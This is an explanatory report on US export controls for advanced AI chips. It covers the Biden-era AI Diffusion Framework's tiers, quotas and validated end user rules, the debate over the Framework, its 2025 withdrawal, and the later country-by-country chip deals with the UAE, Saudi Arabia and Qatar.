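| Chips in 790 million TPP | 49,899 | 21,944 |

The B200 is Nvidia's data-center successor to the H100. Nvidia rates it at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 36,000. A country that waited for the B200 would have received fewer than half as many chips as one that bought H100s, but the same total arithmetic performance. The more serious problem for Tier 2 countries was that their allocation stayed fixed for three years while the leading developers' clusters grew. BIS expected those developers to keep increasing their scale "by several multiples each year".

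Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, regardless of population. India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Iceland one for every eight. The Framework also had no procedure for dividing an allocation among a country's companies, so one large early order could have used up most of it.

To discourage companies from reserving chips they did not need, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited these licenses to one year instead of the usual four. Chips exported before 2025 did not count. If a chip failed or its owner moved it to another country, BIS would stop counting it. The agency planned to publish running totals on its website.

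A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House wanted such governments to align their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with American ones. The space for these countries' names in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) was still empty on 25 February. Even a country that gave every assurance would have remained in Tier 2 because the rule contained no path to Tier 1, as Rhodium Group notes.

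BIS said that the allocation would let Tier 2 users develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But a country that put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have reached 10^26 operations, BIS's own threshold for the most advanced models, in about two months. The quota alone would therefore have kept Tier 2 countries short of the frontier only if the frontier kept moving, since they would have found it hard to keep up with developers whose clusters were growing several-fold a year.

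### National validated end users

The Framework split the validated end user program for data centers, then a few months old, into a national and a universal version. A company with national status could receive chips in one named country without individual licenses, up to a limit that rose over time. BIS set each company's limit separately, and the chips did not count against the country's allocation.

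| Period | Limit per company and country, in millions of TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 26,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 35,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 53,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 75,000 |
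| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 97,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The figures are totals, so a company that already had 40,000 H100s could add 20,000 in the second quarter of 2025. They convert to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS chose a number of chips and then calculated the TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the limits on the size of the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, with a lag of about 12 months. The limit for early 2026 therefore implies that BIS thought leading developers needed about 120,000 H100s in early 2025, and the 2027 limit implies about 320,000 a year later. A Tier 2 country's entire three-year allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, was less than half of one such cluster in 2025 and about a sixth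 of one in 2026. BIS gave no comparable explanation of how it chose that allocation.

The framework did not limit the number of approved companies per country. With five of them, a Tier 2 country could in principle have had 1.6 million H100s by 2027, over thirty times its ordinary allocation. BIS wanted the small allocation to push companies into the program, where it could inspect them and impose security conditions.

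Under the program's guidelines, a company from a Tier 2 country was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. BIS could revoke the company's status if either government cancelled the arrangement. Another passage of the rule, however, says only that BIS "may" seek such assurances before approving a company.

### Universal validated end users

A company could apply for universal status if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in Tier 1. This single authorization covered data centers everywhere except Tier 3. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentions Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the kind of company the status was meant for.

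A company with universal status could put at most 25% of its AI compute outside Tier 1 and at most 7% in any one Tier 2 country, counting all the compute that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. A Japanese or French company had no such minimum at home and could have put all its compute in other Tier 1 countries.

BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days. It could not add conditions beyond the published guidelines when it first granted the status. The company then had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a data center in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could still require a license for a move between countries.

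### An American and a Malaysian company in Johor

Suppose an American cloud company with universal status wants to build a data center in Johor, Malaysia. It owns the equivalent of one million H100s (about 15.8 billion TPP), with 700,000 in the United States, 150,000 in other Tier 1 countries and 150,000 in Tier 2 countries other than Malaysia.

The 25% limit allows 250,000 chips outside Tier 1, which leaves room for 100,000 more. The 7% limit allows only 70,000 in Malaysia, so it is the stricter limit here. If the company moves 70,000 chips from the United States to Malaysia, it still has 63% of its compute at home, well above the required half.

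If it buys new chips for Johor instead, its total grows and the limit grows slightly with it. The largest number of new chips, x, satisfies

x = 0.07 × (1,000,000 + x)

which gives about 75,300. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia, the company would need about 1.43 million altogether, so it would have to add roughly 330,000 in other countries as well. For every seven chips in Malaysia it had to own 93 somewhere else. The 25% limit also meant that it could fill its 7% in only three Tier 2 countries, with 4% left for a fourth.

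The company would have to run the chips itself or find another operator with universal status, because BIS required both the owner and the operator to have it. A Malaysian operator could get this status only if its ultimate parent was in Tier 1. A Malaysian firm could still own the building and provide the guards if it signed the necessary certifications.

A Malaysian cloud company could import up to 1,699 H100s a year without a license, or apply for a license and compete with other buyers for Malaysia's allocation of 50,000. With national status, it could have up to 80,000 in the third quarter of 2025, 120,000 in early 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

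From the third quarter of 2025, the Malaysian company could have had more chips in Johor than an American company with a fleet of one million chips could. The American company would have needed a fleet of about 4.6 million for 7% of it to equal 320,000 chips. Universal status was more useful for expanding into many countries at once than for building one large site. The Malaysian company would have needed a new authorization for each additional country.

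National status was also open to American companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply, with certain limitations. An American company that wanted to build a very large cluster in Johor might have done better with national status. But it would presumably have had to choose between national and universal status, because the 7% limit covered everything a company with universal status owned.

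Without either status, the American company could apply for an ordinary license, and its chips would count against Malaysia's allocation. The rule is unclear about what would happen once that allocation was used up. One paragraph sets a presumption of approval for any buyer based in a Tier 1 country, but another calls for denying further shipments to a Tier 2 country that has reached its limit.

### Security and reporting duties

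Validated end users had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standards that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security also required server rooms without windows, and either a guard patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. The company needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

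An approved company also had to limit its ties to China and the other Tier 3 countries. It could have no links to their military or intelligence services, such as joint research. It had to end its dependence on their advanced AI chips and networking equipment, much as G42 had agreed to do in its deal with Microsoft. It could not give former employees of their governments, armed forces or intelligence services unescorted access to the data center, and it had to vet former employees of their companies more closely.

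The chips could not be used outside Tier 1 to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Even inside Tier 1, the company could not rent them for that purpose to a customer based outside Tier 1. Adjusting an existing model was allowed if it took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. BIS also allowed companies to let customers run models over a network. The White House said countries of concern would keep access for "general-purpose applications from telecommunications to banking". A Chinese bank could therefore have rented chips in Johor to answer its customers' questions.

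Each company had to report twice a year how many controlled chips it had at each site and any it had lost, resold or moved. It had to keep its records for five years and let American officials review them on site. BIS could withdraw a company's status for violations.

Companies with national status also had to name their current customers in these reports. When they applied, they had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", or how long a machine takes to answer a message from a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within two milliseconds shows that the machine is no more than about 200 kilometres away. For chips meant to be in Johor, this would not rule out that they were in Singapore, just across the strait. A location check also cannot show who is using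 a chip over a network, so the customer lists were at least as important.

### Dates

The Framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and BIS accepted comments until then. Shipments already in transit could still arrive under the old rules until 16 June. Approved companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the detailed requirements on data center security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS began counting chips against national quotas in January 2025, so a Tier 2 country could use up part of its quota months before exporters had to follow the new licensing rules.

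Exporters never had to follow most of the rule's requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed in the regulations, and the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still showed the Tier 1 exception in August 2026.

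## January to May 2025: the dispute over the Framework and its withdrawal

Exporters had about four months to prepare for the Framework, and many of the companies and governments it affected spent that time arguing against it. The dispute was over whether the United States should ration chip sales to countries such as India, Poland and Malaysia. Few of the critics said that China should have the best American chips.

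### The case for the Framework

Supporters relied on three premises:

- A country needs a great deal of compute to train the most advanced models.
- The United States and its partners will control nearly all the supply of good AI chips for some years, but not indefinitely.
- Buyers who cannot get such chips elsewhere will accept American conditions on security and on their ties with China.

If all three are true, the United States should set its conditions early, because the same conditions will drive buyers away once Huawei or another Chinese company can fill large orders. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) therefore treats compute as leverage over how AI spreads.

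Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defended the premise about compute in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that American laboratories were increasing their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese laboratories threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow more than fourfold in three years. Anthropic thought that export controls had slowed the Chinese laboratories. But it dated the start of the slowdown to late 2021, almost a year before the first controls on AI chips, so something else must explain at least the start.

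Supporters defended the premise about supply by pointing to the lack of Chinese chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the new rule, the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich said that nobody had found a large AI data center outside China that ran on Chinese-made chips. Heim, another guest, had reviewed about 260 AI systems whose hardware was known and found two trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

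The best precedent for the third premise was G42's deal, in which the company gave up its Chinese hardware to get American chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such slow, one-off deals. Heim compared the result to the international banking system, in which countries get access on demand but the United States can cut them off.

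Some supporters also worried about where American companies would build. Anthropic noted that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and feared the same for data centers because foreign governments were offering large subsidies. It thought the United States could depend on foreign data centers within three to five years. The shift had hardly begun. According to CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters in Tier 1. Heim assumed that officials had set the Framework's percentages to preserve this existing distribution.

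Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, because a rule that kept chips in the United States would have left more of them for Anthropic and the cloud companies that supply it. The company wrote that a shortage of chips was limiting American laboratories and that the industry could not build enough data centers both at home and abroad.

Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was also uneven. It mentioned processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump and chips packed with live lobsters. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions* reports that Nvidia accused the company of telling "tall tales". The article Anthropic cited for the fake bump is about Intel desktop processors. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, about $226 each, when an AI data-center chip cost around $30,000. A third case was much more relevant, and concerned alleged fraud in Singapore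 over $390 million of servers.

### Objections and replies

On the day BIS announced the Framework, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about its limits on some EU countries. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Framework put some EU countries in a less favourable tier than others, even though goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, a problem that Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* also raises.

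Barath Harithas of CSIS thought Malaysia had the most to lose. Analysts expected its data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. They also expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity, so part of the industry that Malaysia wanted to protect worried American officials.

Defenders replied that the limits would hardly affect most countries. The Carnegie Endowment thought the limits mattered mainly to the few countries with the ambition and means to build large AI data centers. Goodrich pointed out that the fastest supercomputer in the United States, which models nuclear weapons, had 44,000 processors, fewer than the 50,000 each country was allocated. He thought Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on using AI than on building its own AI.

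Harithas did not think this answered the complaint. He wrote that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". A larger quota would not have removed that grievance. He accepted that causing offence might be worthwhile if human-level AI was only two or three years away, but thought it self-defeating if the United States wanted long-term control. Much of his disagreement with Anthropic was about how soon such AI would arrive. Anthropic expected AI on a par with Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to build it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

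Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle argued that buyers facing American quotas would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Oracle called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which according to CSIS would probably have put the company over the 7% limit for a single country.

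Biden administration officials replied that China could not yet export many AI chips, because it was still stockpiling and smuggling foreign ones for its own use. Goodrich added that few companies outside the United States and China had the skill to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips. Heim agreed with them about 2025 but thought the policy would most likely fail if officials assumed that conditions would stay the same.

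Harithas also thought that Huawei could not soon replace the restricted American chips. He worried more about a "Third Way", in which Tier 2 countries would develop modest, specialized chips or adopt open-weight models that need less compute. China was already the leading supplier of such models. Huawei's limited production does not answer this concern, since anyone can download a Chinese model and run it on American chips, so a country could move away from American AI without exceeding its quota.

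Nvidia called the Framework a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages. Even Goodrich, who defended it, wondered whether the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could administer something so large. Heim thought it might reduce the number of licenses, letting officials concentrate on the largest data centers. Microsoft, for example, had needed a separate license for every shipment to the Emirates, but under the Framework a single approval as a universal validated end user would replace those licenses.

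The Tier 2 companies would have had a harder time. Four federal departments had to review each application for national status, and Harithas noted that operators usually borrow heavily to build. A Malaysian company waiting for approval would have owed loan payments without any chips to earn revenue. He expected many such companies to lease their buildings to American cloud companies that already had approval. American officials could count that as a success because American companies would control the chips, but it would have confirmed Malaysian suspicions about the purpose of the rule.

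The Framework's chip limits would have dated quickly. Harithas calculated that an allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and about 6,400 of whatever chip was current in 2027. These counts exaggerate the loss, because the total arithmetic performance would not have changed. But a country whose limit was fixed for three years would still have fallen behind developers whose clusters kept growing, which gave it a reason to resent the limit.

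Heim expected some ordinary computer chips to eventually reach the performance threshold that BIS had used to identify AI chips. BIS would then have to raise the threshold or control products it had never meant to cover. He also thought the controls should extend to chips such as the H20, because developers were getting better results by giving models more compute to answer questions. BIS could address both problems by revising the controls regularly, if it kept pace with the technology.

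**Lost revenue.** Nvidia's sales pay for the development of its next chips, so a limit on sales could eventually slow American technology. Whether the Framework would have reduced sales depends on whether chips or data centers to run them were in shorter supply. If Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made, as Anthropic's account of the shortage implies, chips that could not be sold to Malaysia would have been sold to other buyers, such as data centers in Virginia. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought some of those sales would be lost because Western countries did not have enough data centers with spare power. Goodrich advised watching what companies told their shareholders, since some had predicted disaster from earlier controls and then reported no effect.

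A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers' research draws on data about how people use their models, and that only worldwide use supplies enough of it. But the Framework left foreigners free to use American models over the internet, so the argument applies mainly to customers who need a model to run in their own country, such as banks with strict privacy rules.

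### What critics wanted instead

Most critics objected to the Framework's design. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the quantity limits for Tier 2 and keep the security standards, although Microsoft was among the few companies for which the rule arguably made foreign expansion easier, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025). But Microsoft also had plans in several Tier 2 countries. The European Commission wanted unlimited sales to the whole EU. Harithas suggested a "Tier 2A", with larger allocations for countries that improved their enforcement, and a yearly review of the limits.

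Anthropic, too, wanted to let countries move up if they signed agreements against smuggling. But it also wanted to lower the limit on orders that needed no license. The limit was 1,700 H100s, which allowed purchases of about $40 million without review.

Oracle went further. It wanted American companies to "flood the zone", on the theory that selling as widely as possible preserves the US lead. The Cato comment suggests a similar view. Adjusting the quotas would not satisfy people who think this way, because they don't believe the United States gains by restricting sales to countries that are not adversaries.

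Later events can test only some of this. The quotas never applied, so nobody can observe how India would have reacted to three years of them, or how many chips Nvidia would have failed to sell. Observers can still see whether foreign buyers accept security conditions without a quota, whether chips are diverted from countries where they need no license, and whether BIS can handle the applications it already gets.

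If Huawei sold large numbers of AI chips abroad within a year or two, the Framework's supporters would have been wrong about supply. Low sales would not fully vindicate them, though, because buyers who can get Nvidia's chips without a quota have less reason to look elsewhere.

### The new administration and DeepSeek

In January, it was not obvious that President Trump would reject the Framework. The Republican-chaired House committee on China had urged the Biden administration to issue it. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, defended its approach in the Wall Street Journal with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The rule favoured data centers in the United States and gave the president something to bargain with. Harithas thought Trump was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule.

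On 20 January, the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. Rhodium Group describes R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in one day.

Both sides cited R1 as evidence. Opponents said it showed that a Chinese company could compete without large numbers of the latest chips, so the Framework would offend dozens of countries for little benefit. Supporters quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the "embargo on high-end chips" his company's main constraint. Ashley Lin and Heim, both of RAND, concluded that the United States should improve its controls rather than reduce them.

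The supporters had the stronger argument about training. A laboratory with more chips can also use DeepSeek's published methods, and Rhodium Group expected American developers to respond by building larger models rather than buying fewer chips. But R1 weakened the case for quotas on third countries. The quotas were meant partly to make Tier 2 countries depend on American AI, and any of those countries could now download a very good Chinese model for free.

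As opposition grew in April, a group of Republican senators asked Trump to rescind the rule, writing that companies faced "mounting uncertainty, stalled investments" and the loss of foreign partners. In early May a Commerce Department spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one.

### The announcement of 13 May

Two days before the compliance deadline, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce the Framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

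These reasons repeat complaints about the Framework's design. Kessler did not say that the United States should stop deciding which countries could have its chips, and the word "trusted" implies that it would continue to. President Trump was in Riyadh that day, on a tour of Gulf states that wanted to buy large numbers of the chips.

BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and later issue a replacement. The law firm Baker McKenzie's note, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, points out that BIS gave neither a date nor any indication of the contents. In January, the Carnegie Endowment had said that a new administration that scrapped the rule would need its own way to stop smuggling and remote access, and its own terms for countries that trade with both the United States and China, but the announcement left most of this open.

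Some members of Congress wanted to keep parts of the Framework. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked that the replacement encourage companies to use mostly U.S.-based compute to train the most advanced models. They also wanted strict security rules for data centers abroad.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wrote in July that the Framework had sent "a clear signal" that the United States was willing and able to control access to compute. If Harithas was right about how countries respond to dependence, foreign governments still had a reason to look for alternatives after the withdrawal of the rule removed the quotas.

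### Three guidance documents

BIS published three documents with the announcement. They set no quotas and mostly explained how BIS interpreted existing rules. *Rescind and Replace* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the change as a shift from worldwide allocations to stricter checks by companies on their own customers, under threat of tougher enforcement.

The longest document was BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It lists eleven warning signs. A seller should be suspicious, for example, if a customer:

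- had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began
- has almost no presence online, or gives a home address for a large order
- will not say where its parent company has its headquarters
- cannot confirm that its data center has enough power and cooling for the chips
- rents out compute and cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese companies.

BIS also recommended checking when a new customer was founded, visiting the data center or hiring an auditor to do so, and looking more closely at any site with more than ten megawatts of power for AI servers, enough to run several thousand H100s.

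Most of these checks were voluntary, but ignoring them was risky. BIS warned that exporters may not "self-blind", and a seller that had the list and overlooked three warning signs would find it hard to plead ignorance. The Framework would have required approved companies to count their chips twice a year and let inspectors in. The guidance instead left most of the checking to sellers, often before delivery, even though they earned money only if the sale went ahead.

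Another document dealt with Chinese companies that train models on chips in other countries. BIS (2025) presented it as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It said that a license might be needed for exporting chips to a cloud company, for transferring chips within a country, or for an American's help with the training. This applied if those involved knew that the model was for a company based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau and that it would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

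The second half of that condition made the requirement narrow. A data center in Johor that trained a shopping model for a Chinese retailer would not need a license under this requirement. The operator also would not usually know whether a customer's general-purpose model would end up with an intelligence service. BIS also made the broader threat that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if the company had broken no rule. A cautious operator might turn away Chinese customers for that reason alone.

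The third document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), names three Huawei AI chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed such chips with American software or made them with equipment based on American technology, and had probably done so without the required licenses. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of such a violation to buy, sell, finance, service or use the item. A company in Brazil or Malaysia that installed Ascend chips therefore risked fines, criminal charges and the loss of access to American goods. BIS made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to test it or take it apart.

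The administration had dropped the quotas that were expected to push buyers towards Huawei, but it evidently took the possibility of Chinese competition seriously, since it was now trying to make Huawei's chips legally dangerous to use. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Within days it changed the announcement to mention only "the risks" of using them; Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the updated press release to 16 May. The guidance itself still presumed a violation. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, so a company with business in both countries could face penalties whether it used the chips or refused them.

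## From May 2025: country-by-country deals in place of tiers

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Framework, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of an AI campus planned to reach five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would lead the project. It would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Under the Framework, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had been an ordinary Tier 2 country.

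BIS had promised to replace the Framework, but in the meantime most former Tier 2 countries could buy chips without a license. Washington made its deals mainly with countries that had needed licenses since 2023, especially three Gulf states with the money and energy to build on a very large scale.

### What each side promises

Under a deal with Qatar, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to its 23 November press release, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets security requirements for physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are. BIS monitors compliance.

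After the United States signs an agreement of this kind, BIS still has to authorise the chip exports, so the deal amounts to a promise about how BIS will decide. Washington can therefore withhold licenses until the other government has met its commitments.

The partner country's side of these deals usually includes investment in the United States. In May 2025 the UAE promised to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. The Commerce Department connects the Qatari deal to an economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion", which is more than five times Qatar's annual output, so it can hardly be a spending plan for the next few years. Governments also promise to protect the technology, and their companies promise to avoid Chinese suppliers. The Emirati company G42 had already given up its Chinese hardware for its 2024 deal with Microsoft.

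The Qatari limit, as announced, counts chips regardless of speed, whereas the Framework's limits counted TPP. If QAI bought 100,000 GB300s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2025, it would have the equivalent of roughly 380,000 H100s, since each GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000. The Framework would have limited an approved company to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in 2027. Faster chips released later would give QAI still more computing power under the same limit.

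Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that a rack of the newest chips weighs about two tons and that an inspector can simply visit and count them. A count can reveal missing chips, but not who is using the chips over a network. For that, BIS depends on the operator's customer records. An American operator has more to lose from false records, since BIS can fine it at home and refuse it licenses everywhere else.

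### The United Arab Emirates

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centers there.

Licenses came more slowly and for far fewer chips. In September 2025 Microsoft received licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s. Bloomberg reported in October that BIS had approved other sales after the Emiratis made plans for a matching investment, but none directly to G42. On 19 November, Commerce authorised exports of GB300s to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). Each could buy up to 35,000, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews (*США разрешили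 ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, 2026).

If each GB300 counts as one processor, 35,000 of them come to about 2.1 billion TPP, well over twice what the Framework allocated to an ordinary Tier 2 country for three years. But the Framework would also have allowed an approved Emirati company 1.6 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 2.7 billion from April 2026, so the first licenses for G42 were only a few months ahead of the abandoned schedule. The announced 100,000 chips a year would have exceeded that schedule by a wide margin.

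In July 2026 BIS went much further. Its new rule, printed as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of approved recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
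- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these recipients can buy. Anyone else, including an American developer such as Anthropic, can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review license applications, have no stated role.

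The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to become American companies by then or to apply again. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42. American ownership would give US courts and regulators more power over the company, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

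BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE had just helped the United States in its war with Iran. Freifeld (2026) adds in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the decision creates revenue for American technology companies.

Critics asked what the United States had gained. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found the return unclear. Their view has some support, because the UAE had already promised in May 2025 the matching investments that it "reaffirmed" in July. The UAE did help during the war, but that also came before the rule. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could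 keep a data center secure.

Others objected to the president's financial interests. Under the rule, BIS also intends to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement "smells like" it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The known facts don't establish that the payments influenced the rule, but people are more likely to suspect such influence when the government negotiates an exemption for named companies than when it applies a formula.

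Chip deliveries are harder to track than licenses. The firmest figure is still Microsoft's, the equivalent of 21,500 A100s. G42 said in January 2026 that it expected its first chips within months. In December 2026 its subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned five gigawatts, and the finished buildings may still lack most of their chips.

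The war has also changed the plan. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and Iran named Stargate UAE as a target. By September the UAE was replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area, according to Reuters reporting cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). This would make the chips harder to destroy but give inspectors more places to visit.

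### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025. By September 2026 the company had partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and xAI, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). The article puts the potential size of its data centers at several gigawatts.

The gap between planned purchases and licenses is widest in Saudi Arabia. On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department authorized 35,000, about 6% of that number. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain during the visit.

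In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller program of around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting that quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Most of this capacity would therefore be located in Saudi Arabia but used by an American customer.

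In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain said that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were already live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). They did not say how many. The July 2026 exemptions did not cover Saudi Arabia, so exporters still need a license for each Saudi buyer.

| | Announced | Authorised by Washington | Installed or built |
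|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW in total; reportedly 500,000 chips a year | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no numerical limit for approved recipients since July 2026 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s at Microsoft by late 2025; buildings for 200 MW in commissioning |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips; 500 MW with xAI | 35,000 GB300s for Humain | AMD systems in service, number undisclosed |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce has agreed to authorise them | Agreement announced on 23 November 2026 |

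The power figures give a rough idea of how many chips the plans would require. If Humain's 27,000 chips use the whole 84 megawatts, each accounts for about 3.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 chips and the full five gigawatts about 1.6 million.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals started with rich buyers who were eager for chips. The administration also looked for customers elsewhere through the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered the program's creation on 23 July 2025 to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI.

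The program is meant to sell "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a customer needs to use AI. A Federal Register notice of October 2025 lists the parts: chips, storage, networking, cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. Few companies supply all of these, so Commerce invites companies to apply in groups. Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and state what federal help it wants.

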